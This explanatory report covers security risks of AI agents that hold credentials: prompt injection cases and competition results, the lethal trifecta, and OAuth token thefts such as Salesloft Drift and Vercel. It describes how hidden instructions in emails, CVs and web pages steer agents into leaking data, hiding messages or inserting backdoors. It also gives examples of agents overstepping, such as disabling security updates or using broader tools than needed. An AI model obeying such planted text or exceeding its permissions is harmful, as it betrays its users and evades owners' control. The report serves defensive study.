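# Security risks of AI agents with access to outside systems, credentials and software supply chains

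## What can an AI agent reach, and whose authority does it use?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as those for reading a mailbox, running code or changing the settings of a cloud account. Many tools work on systems that require a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves its holder is allowed access. People who deploy agents therefore give them credentials, and an agent can then act in a code repository or an accounts system without a person approving each step.

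An agent's *reach* is everything that the agent, or someone who takes it over, could read, change or publish with the credentials it holds. Reach has little to do with the task. An agent correcting a spelling mistake has the same reach as one rebuilding a payroll system if both run with the same credentials. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which links the risk an agent can introduce directly to its privileges. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad access, and to keep them to low-risk, non-sensitive work.

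### One action, step by step

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find last month's invoice from a supplier and forward it to the accounts department. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the cycle that follows.

1. The application sends the model the worker's request, together with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call. This is only structured text: the name of a tool (search the mailbox) and some inputs (the supplier's name, the month). Nothing has happened outside the application yet.
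3. The application runs the code for that tool. Here the credential comes in, because the code attaches it to the request that goes to the mail service. The model itself need never see the key.
4. The mail service checks the credential and returns either the messages or an error.
5. The application adds that response to the model's working text, beside the worker's request and the earlier tool call, and runs the model again. The model then writes an answer or issues another call, perhaps to send the invoice on.

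The cycle repeats for each call the task needs. At step 4, the mail service receives the credential and the request but not the worker's original instruction, so it cannot check whether the call serves that instruction. At step 5, text from outside enters the model's input alongside the worker's own words. If one of the emails contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may act on it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an agent follows instructions placed in material it reads, as if they came from its user. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that an injected instruction that makes a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent with tools run code or send private data out.

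### Tokens, servers, registries and pipelines

Programs commonly use an access token to connect to a service. This is a credential that a service issues to a program so that it can act for a user or organisation without their password. A token usually has *scopes*, which list the kinds of action it permits, such as reading files but not writing them. Many are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from whoever presents them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or somebody cancels it.

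The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that uses it to offer tools to an agent. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* describes typical uses such as reading an email thread and replying, or opening a codebase and deploying an update. In July 2026 the project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads are a better measure of how much software builds on MCP than of how many people use it.

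The Model Context Protocol's rules on credentials, *Authorization* (2026), make authorization optional. If a remote server requires it, the agent's software attaches an access token to every request, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. A server on the user's own machine typically takes its credentials from the environment it runs in. The software should request only the scopes it needs, but if the server does not specify them, the software requests every scope the server lists. When a server rejects a request for lack of permission, the software can ask for a new token that combines the old scopes with the missing ones, so a token may well be broader at the end of a long job than at the start.

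Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends the fallback by arguing that general-purpose software cannot know which scopes a task needs, and that the user can decide at the consent screen. This defence depends on users paying attention to that screen, but the same guidance warns that people turn away from consent screens that list too many scopes. It also lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

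Much software consists of other people's code. A package registry is a public store, such as npm or PyPI, from which programs download shared code. A build pipeline is the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes a project's code, and it often holds the project's publishing credentials. Outside code, registries and build systems together make up the software supply chain. An agent that writes software installs packages from strangers and may also be able to publish code that strangers install.

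Pipelines can also give an agent access well beyond its own credentials. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. If that agent can start a pipeline, the pipeline runs outside the sandbox, often with credentials for live systems that nobody gave the agent.

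### Why agents inherit so much

Programs have long run with the rights of the account that starts them. Goel uses the term *ambient authority* for what an agent gets this way: credentials stored in the machine's settings, network access, and permission to run commands. The agent gets these from the environment it runs in, without anyone granting them for the task. Local MCP servers also run with the privileges of the software that launches them.

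A tool that runs commands makes this worse because it undoes the separation in step 3 above. A command can read the key from the machine's settings, so the application no longer keeps the key from the model.

Goel tested how readily this happens with a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running commands, sending web requests and starting a pipeline. It went through four staged tasks ten times each without defences. In the task on ambient authority, untrusted commands could reach secrets in the machine's settings, and the agent accessed them in all ten runs. It followed instructions planted in repository files in nine runs out of ten. On a task that needed only file reading and writing, it used the more powerful command tool in four runs out of ten. The samples are small, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about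 70%. Goel also designed the tasks to expose the problem, so the results are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. But every component worked as its makers intended, so fixing software bugs would not have prevented any of this behaviour.

In an example from the joint guidance, a fictional company lets an agent handle purchasing. For convenience, the company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, on the day the agent goes live.

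The outside system usually cannot tell the agent from its owner. A service that issues a token to a particular application can record which application called, but not whether a person pressed a button or a model produced the call after reading a stranger's email. According to a draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, the identity field in common sign-in standards names the human user and not the agent acting for them, and there is no standard mechanism for several agents under one account. The draft has no official standing, but the joint guidance describes a similar problem, in which an attacker's actions through a trusted agent look legitimate in the logs and are detected late.

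Work on a remedy is at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains one of those sign-in standards, listed agent identity and delegated authority among the problems still to solve. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk by one of the paper's writers. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. The joint guidance already recommends that developers give every agent its own identity and keys. That would let a service cut off one misbehaving agent without locking out its owner, but it would not by itself reduce what the agent can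 reach.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

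Hardy traced the fault to the staff's decision to add the extra permission, not to any faulty code. From then on, the compiler held authority from both the company and the user, and it could not mark which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The engineers first let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities, but they soon found programs that needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, single objects that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user could then pass the compiler only those files that the user already had the right to change.

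Agents fit the description closely. In the agencies' purchasing example, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. In Goel's milder case, an employee who cannot open a repository asks the company's agent for its contents, and the agent, which has access, provides them.

The comparison with Hardy's compiler has limits. The compiler took only a file name from a user, while an agent may take whole instructions from any text it reads. A personal coding agent also often has only one source of authority, its owner, whose rights cover both the wanted and the unwanted action, so separating sources of authority does not help. Least privilege can help, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

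### One file, two tokens

The following example shows how much smaller the grant can be. The figures are invented, but the token rules are those of GitHub, a code-hosting service. A developer asks a coding agent to fix one file in a repository that belongs to the developer's employer. The developer's account can read and change 60 repositories: 10 personal ones, 42 that belong to the employer, and 8 that belong to an open-source project. One of those 8 holds a library that 20,000 other projects install, and its build pipeline publishes every accepted change to npm.

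The agent first holds a classic GitHub personal access token, with scopes for reading and writing code. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, such a token gives access to every repository in the user's own account and every organisation repository the user can access, unless an organisation restricts it. It need not have an expiry date. GitHub removes tokens that go unused for a year, but an agent that works every day keeps its token active, as does a thief who uses it.

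The agent then holds an installation token instead. GitHub issues these tokens to registered apps, and each one expires after an hour. The developer restricts the token to the one repository and to reading and writing code.

| | Account-wide token | One repository, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| A thief can read | Code, and any passwords left in it, in 60 repositories | The same in 1 repository |
| A thief can change | Files in all 60 | Any file in that 1, not only the one that needs fixing |
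| A thief can publish | A new version of the library, through its pipeline, to 20,000 projects | Nothing, unless that repository's own pipeline publishes changes |
| For how long | Until someone notices and cancels the token | At most 1 hour |
| Where the owners and users may be | Portugal, Germany, Canada and India, plus any country where someone installs the library | Germany, plus the countries of the employer's customers if its pipeline ships the change |

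If the developer notices the theft after 30 days, the account-wide token has exposed 60 repositories for 720 hours each, or 43,200 repository-hours, compared with at most one for the narrow token. This comparison somewhat overstates the narrow token's advantage, because copying a repository takes minutes and a thief who gets a fresh token has up to an hour. The time limit mostly protects against thieves who find a token later, for instance in an old log. If the file had been in the library, the narrow token might have been enough to reach all 20,000 projects. If the app's signing key is on the same machine as the agent, anyone who steals that key can keep issuing new one-hour tokens.

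Narrow tokens also take more effort. If the developer leaves out the list of repositories, the installation token covers every repository the app can access, so the default is again broad access. GitHub's other option, a fine-grained personal token, can be limited to selected repositories, but it cannot yet work across several organisations or contribute to a public project where the user is not a member. Some developers therefore have a practical reason to keep the broad token. The broad token is also harder to give up because, according to the MCP project's security guidance, cancelling it interrupts every job that depends on it.

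### Three routes to harm

Harm can come about in three ways, and in each of them the outside system may see a perfectly valid credential.

An outsider can steer the agent through text it reads. In the agencies' example, an agent that monitors email downloads malware because a phishing message contained instructions to do so. The agent makes the calls itself, from its usual machine and with its own keys, so the evidence of what went wrong is mainly in the text it read.

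An outsider can also steal the agent's credentials or poison its software. Theft is easiest where organisations leave credentials unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or store them carelessly. The thief can then use the credentials without the agent, so any caution its makers trained into the model no longer applies. Attackers can poison the components an agent downloads by publishing a tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one, or by tampering with a package that the agent loads while it runs. Poisoning overlaps with steering, because a tampered tool can both copy the agent's credentials and return text that redirects it.

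An agent can also overstep with no outsider involved. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they force restarts. The agent uses only permissions that its owner gave it, so an investigator would find no intruder or stolen key.

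## How can text that an agent reads make it act against its user?

An agent's model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and its tools' output as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what should come next. Developers label the parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than tool output. But the labels are also text in that sequence, and although a well-trained model usually follows them, nothing outside the model forces it to.

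Anyone who can write text that an agent reads can try to give it instructions. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. It describes a recruiter who has a model score each CV against the job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the recruiter sees an ordinary CV with a good score.

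### Why databases have a fix and models do not

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Early websites often built a command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, such as a name to look up. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could make the database run it, and so read or erase records. Security researchers call this SQL injection.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. Because the command is already set, the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

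The name "prompt injection" comes from this older attack. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was given a text to translate that told it to ignore the translation and write something else, and it did. A day later the programmer Simon Willison named the problem. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for a fix like the one for the older attack, with separate inputs for instructions and data. One OpenAI model already had two such inputs, but it still followed instructions placed in the data. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that this kind of fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

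In these early examples, the attacker typed straight into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in text the application reads, which they called indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page a person had open in the browser, and hidden text on that page changed how the chatbot behaved. They also anticipated email assistants that would read a planted instruction and spread it by sending it on.

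Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would solve only part of the problem. An agent told to pay an invoice has to take the account number from the invoice. If a fraudster has changed the number, the agent sends the money to the wrong place without following any planted instruction, just as a parameterised query will store a false address. In other tasks, instructions and data are harder to separate. An agent that fixes reported bugs is supposed to act on what strangers write, so its developers cannot simply train it to ignore them.

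### The lethal trifecta

An injected instruction is dangerous only if the agent has the means to carry it out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that finds invoices in an office worker's mailbox and forwards them has all three, since the mailbox is private, strangers can send messages to it, and the agent can send mail.

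This kind of theft requires all three capabilities, so removing any one of them prevents it. Without access to private data, a hijacked agent has nothing worth sending. If it reads only text that its owner wrote or checked, the attacker has nowhere to put the instruction. If it cannot send data out, it may still obey the instruction and collect the files, but the attacker won't receive them. Removing this last capability is harder than it seems, because loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click can also carry data out.

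The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body set up by companies that train the most capable models. Its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* applies the idea to an email agent, which could process only mail from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. These measures narrow a capability without removing it, so a stranger's message can still reach the agent if a trusted colleague forwards it. The brief also acknowledges that such limits may make an agent less useful. Many people want an email assistant precisely to deal with mail from strangers.

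EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows the three capabilities working together. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails, documents and chats to answer questions. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material, follow the instructions and send some of that material to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything. The flaw exposed whatever Copilot could retrieve for that person. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said that the flaw had not affected any customers.

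Willison lists more than a dozen other products in which researchers had found flaws of this kind since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub's official MCP server. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. That protects the product, but the model is still just as easy to mislead. It also does little for people who connect tools from several makers, because no vendor controls the whole combination.

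Planted text can still harm the user when data theft is blocked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a scenario in which a planted message makes an email agent mark an urgent note about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary. No data leaves the company, but the user misses the deadline. In a coding scenario, the agent adds a backdoor to the program it was supposed to repair. An agent with no private data could still delete files or place orders. Keeping out untrusted text would prevent all of these attacks, though it would not help against stolen credentials or the agent's own mistakes.

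### Injection in real use

Most of the cases on Willison's list are findings by researchers, who showed that an attack worked and told the vendor. But members of the public began misusing the technique almost as soon as it had a name. In mid-September 2022 a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon noticed that it followed orders in their posts, and got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The bot could only post, so the attacks did little more than embarrass the startup. Attackers have since planted instructions in bug reports and software packages. A coding agent that reads them may hold valuable credentials.

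Known cases probably understate the total, so a shortage of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to read only an agent's final reply, and that the full record of its actions is often too long to check. If the attack also makes the agent write a normal-looking reply, the victim may never learn of it.

### How often do attacks succeed?

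The security company Gray Swan AI ran the largest public test from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and reported the results with the UK AI Security Institute in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for prizes worth $171,800. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the agent violated a specific rule, for instance by showing a user another patient's medical records. Automated judges made the first decision, and human experts heard appeals. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, roughly one in 29, and participants got every model to break a rule in every scenario.

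The competition's published success rates are higher because they count sessions instead of single attempts. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that the participant typed directly to the agent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. One possible reason is that developers had trained their models more against hostile users than against attacks hidden in documents.

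Dziemian and colleagues report on a later Gray Swan competition that covered only indirect injection and set a stricter test for success. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and an automated judge scored the reply. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staff of several companies whose models were tested, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, co-wrote the paper.

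The paper calls its rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker rarely knows that much. But the bound does not account for more skilful attackers. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find such attacks, on an internal copy of the competition. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%.

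More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. A model's family and training seemed to matter more. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model and reuse it widely, without knowing which model a victim's agent runs on.

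Developers now publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. The results depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that an automated attacker that adapts to its target succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks, and in 2.09% once Anthropic added safeguards. For browser agents, the figure before safeguards was 31%. The coding figure may have risen between the two cards because the attacker was stronger, so the rise does not show that the newer model is weaker.

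The results from summer 2026 are better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, that test uses 1,130 attack patterns in 28 scenarios, and a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time.

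TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers a 3 August update, reports that the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 versions failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that GPT-Red generated. Indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version. These are rates per attempt in OpenAI's own test environments, so they cannot be compared directly with results from other tests, and they do not give the chance that a particular company will suffer a breach.

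Defenses against injections have not improved steadily either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Anthropic's card reported this, but under a reassuring headline. The analysis also found comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

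### What repetition does to a small chance

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 87%.

In real tests, the attack success rate rises more slowly. The table below compares published results with the rates expected if every attempt were independent and as likely to succeed as the first. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and cover attacks that Gray Swan rated very strong. The other two models' figures are the VentureBeat and Gray Swan results above.

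| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, broader Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The main reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If no attack ever works in nine out of ten scenarios, and each attempt in the tenth has a 10% chance of working, the average chance per attempt is 1%. With 200 attempts in each scenario, at least one will almost certainly succeed in the tenth, but none will in the other nine. Attacks therefore succeed in 10% of the scenarios, far below 87%.

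Something similar happened in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final count. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of scenarios would be expected to have at least one success, but only 35% did. Some of that difference may also come from participants spreading their effort unevenly.

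An attacker can beat these averages by choosing a scenario where the agent is vulnerable and learning from each failed attempt. David C advises defenders to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

Attackers with no particular target can also send the same message to many agents. If the message has a 0.2% chance of working on each of 10,000 agents, the expected number of successes is 20. This holds even if the outcomes are correlated, but if all the agents run on the same model, the actual number could be anywhere from zero to far more than 20.

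### Can developers solve this in the model itself?

According to the NCSC, defences may never fully stop these attacks. In its article, David C argues that detecting attacks, marking outside text as data and training models to put instructions first all add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not have. The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A designer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that a language model always carries some risk, and that the practical aim is to make attacks less likely and less harmful.

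OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Its March 2026 guidance advises developers to limit what a successful manipulation can do instead of relying on recognising every malicious input, according to the security vendor Penligent. The Frontier Model Forum says that robust security should not rest on detection alone, and recommends limits outside the model that no text can override.

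A more hopeful view is that attack success rates are falling quickly enough to matter. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as nearly immune when it runs in Anthropic's own software, and The Decoder's headline suggests that the problem may be solved for browser agents. Other developers' models have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the same set of successful attacks against two generations of Google's model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. If training keeps cutting the success rate this quickly, attacks could become too unreliable to be worth the effort for most criminals, even without a guarantee that models will resist every attack.

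The browser result probably does not settle the matter. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers will try, which they are not, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of just over 2%. In the broader test, the same model failed 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also note that new attacks, adapted to a particular defence, have beaten defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero.

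A low attack success rate in a finished product may also be due in large part to the software around the model. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Some of the progress users see could therefore disappear when another company builds its own agent on the same model.

Part of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. Someone who wants an agent to sort newsletters can accept a small failure rate, as people accept that spam filters miss some messages. A low average failure rate is much less reassuring when an attacker can choose the target and keep trying, which is why Willison calls a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. On the evidence so far, training has made attacks much harder, but nobody has shown that it can give the kind of guarantee that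 a parameterised query gives. David C suggests that organisations assume any agent that reads outside text can be hijacked, and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If they could not tolerate the potential damage, the task may not suit a language model.

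## What happens when an agent's links to cloud and business services are stolen?

A thief who has an agent's credentials does not need prompt injection. The thief may not even have to attack the user to get them, because the company that makes the AI product often stores them.

Suppose a sales team connects an AI chat product to the service where it keeps its client records. Someone on the team signs in to that service, with a password and perhaps a code from a phone, and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues an access token and a refresh token to the product's maker under OAuth, a common standard for such connections. The access token may last only an hour or so. The refresh token usually lasts much longer, and the maker can exchange it for new access tokens without anyone signing in again, so the product can update records even when no one on the team is working. The maker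 keeps these tokens on its own servers, alongside its other customers' tokens.

The service checked the password and the code only once, when the team made the connection, so someone who steals the stored tokens needs neither. Some services accept a refresh token only together with a secret that identifies the maker's application. But the maker stores that secret too, so an intruder may well find both the token and the secret.

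Each product a company connects exposes it to the security problems of that product's maker as well as its own. If every maker had a 1% chance per year of having its tokens stolen (an invented figure), and the risks were independent, a company using products from ten makers would have an almost 10% chance each year that at least one of them was robbed of its tokens. The company's own defences wouldn't change that chance. An attacker who breaks into one maker can reach hundreds of its customers.

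### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep records of clients, deals and support requests. An intruder used stolen Drift tokens to enter customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August 2025 or earlier until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group and its incident response firm Mandiant.

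The intruder exported large volumes of data, including records of client accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and then searched it for credentials such as keys to Amazon's cloud, passwords, and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google judged that collecting credentials was the main purpose of the theft. People often paste passwords into support requests, so the intruder could use the stolen records to get into systems that had never been connected to Drift.

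Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to the security firm Field Effect. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Salesforce later disabled all its other connections to Salesloft's products. Because the tokens were stored centrally, the two companies could cut off this access for every customer at once, but they did so 12 days after the first known entry. Cancelling the tokens did not disable the passwords and cloud keys in the stolen data, so each customer had to search its own records for those and replace them.

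Salesloft first indicated that customers who had not linked Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to access email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, the company's email and document service for organisations. The same day, it advised all Drift customers to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google also cancelled the Drift Email tokens and switched off the connection between Drift and Workspace.

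Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* gives the number as up to 700. Both figures count organisations that may have lost data, not confirmed thefts. Google's advisory does not name the victims or their countries. ThaiCERT, in *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), and the UAE Cyber Security Council issued official warnings, but these do not establish that anyone in Thailand or the Emirates lost data. The attacker's location is also uncertain. Field Effect reports that Google linked the group to China, but Google's advisory gives only a tracking name, UNC6395.

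The tokens were valid and the requests appeared to come from Drift, so the intruder did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The intruder deleted some traces, but the logs survived, and Google advised customers to check them for unusual activity by the Drift connection.

Nothing in Google's account suggests that anyone manipulated Drift's model. The same theft would have worked against a product without AI that had the same permissions. AI agents add to the risk mainly by giving companies a reason to create more and broader connections, since an agent meant to answer any question about a client must be able to read nearly everything about that client.

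### Vercel, April 2026

The breach of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, also began with tokens stored by Context.ai, an AI company, according to Vercel (2026) and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). In June 2025, Context.ai launched a consumer office product whose agents could build documents and act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when the product asked for permissions.

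In March 2026 Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its cloud systems. The security firm Trend Micro traces the intrusion to an infection with credential-stealing malware around February. Context.ai hired investigators, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the consumer product. It concluded only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied some consumers' tokens before the shutdown. Closing a product does not by itself cancel its users' tokens, because another company, in this case Google, accepts them.

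The intruder took over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The intruder then read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it runs and often include keys to databases and other services. Customers had not marked these variables as sensitive, a Vercel option that prevents anyone from reading a variable back later.

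Vercel first said that a limited subset of its customers was affected and later added a small number of accounts, but it has not published the total or said which countries were affected. It worked with GitHub, npm and others to confirm that nobody had tampered with the packages it publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October, about six months after disclosing it.

The two companies agree on how the attacker got in but emphasize different things. Vercel describes the attacker as highly sophisticated, based on their speed and knowledge of its systems. Context.ai points out that Vercel's own Workspace settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Both accounts are plausible, since the attacker used that skill after one employee had already granted the access.

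In the Drift case, stolen tokens gave direct access to each customer's data. At Vercel, one employee's token may have been enough to reach many customers, most of whom had probably never heard of Context.ai. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the Vercel incident a double supply chain attack for this reason. The number of stolen tokens is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Vercel also warned that the theft from Context.ai might affect hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations.

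### How many credentials lie in the open?

Attackers can also find credentials without breaking in, because developers leave them in public files. The fullest counts come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells software that finds exposed credentials, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but it publishes what it counted. It runs automated detectors over public GitHub commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history, and can check whether some kinds of credentials still work.

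| What GitGuardian counted | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New credentials in public code | 2025 | Scan of public GitHub commits, about 1.94 billion that year | 28.65 million |
| Credentials for AI services | 2025 | Detectors for those services | 1,275,105 |
| Credentials in MCP configuration files | 2025 | Count of different credentials in public files, then a validity check | 24,008, of which 2,117 worked |
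| Working credentials found in 2022 | January 2026 | Retest of the same set | 64% still worked |

The number of exposed credentials rose by 34% in a year, but public commits rose by 43%, so credentials per commit fell slightly. Most of the increase is probably due to more code being published. Exposed credentials for AI services grew much faster than commits, by 81%, and included 113,000 keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

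MCP credentials are exposed because many popular setup guides advise users to write them straight into the server's configuration file. If the user then publishes the project, the credentials are published too. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* found the same poor practices in such files. According to GitGuardian, 14% of the working credentials were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which can give access to the data. The count of 2,117 working credentials is probably too low, because many kinds of credential can't be checked automatically. GitGuardian could not test 46% of the exposed credentials it rated critical.

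GitGuardian found that commits developers wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exposed credentials at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. This does not show that the agent caused the difference, because people who use coding agents may be newer to programming or may build more projects that need keys. GitGuardian also points out that developers still decide what to publish and can override a warning.

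GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of organisations' internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of the incidents it recorded began outside code, in chat, ticketing and document tools such as Slack and Jira. An agent with access to a company's chats and tickets can read any credentials in them, and so can whoever steals the agent's token. The Drift intruder was searching for credentials like these.

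### Why exposed credentials keep working

Deleting a key from a file does not cancel it. A copy usually remains in the project's history, and the service that issued the key is not notified of the deletion, so the key still works. Somebody has to replace the key at that service and then update every program that uses the old one. Any program they miss stops working. According to GitGuardian, teams leave exposed keys in place because they fear such outages. Often nobody knows who owns a key or what depends on it, particularly if the person who created it has left. Vercel similarly warned its customers that deleting a project or even a whole account would not make the stolen keys safe.

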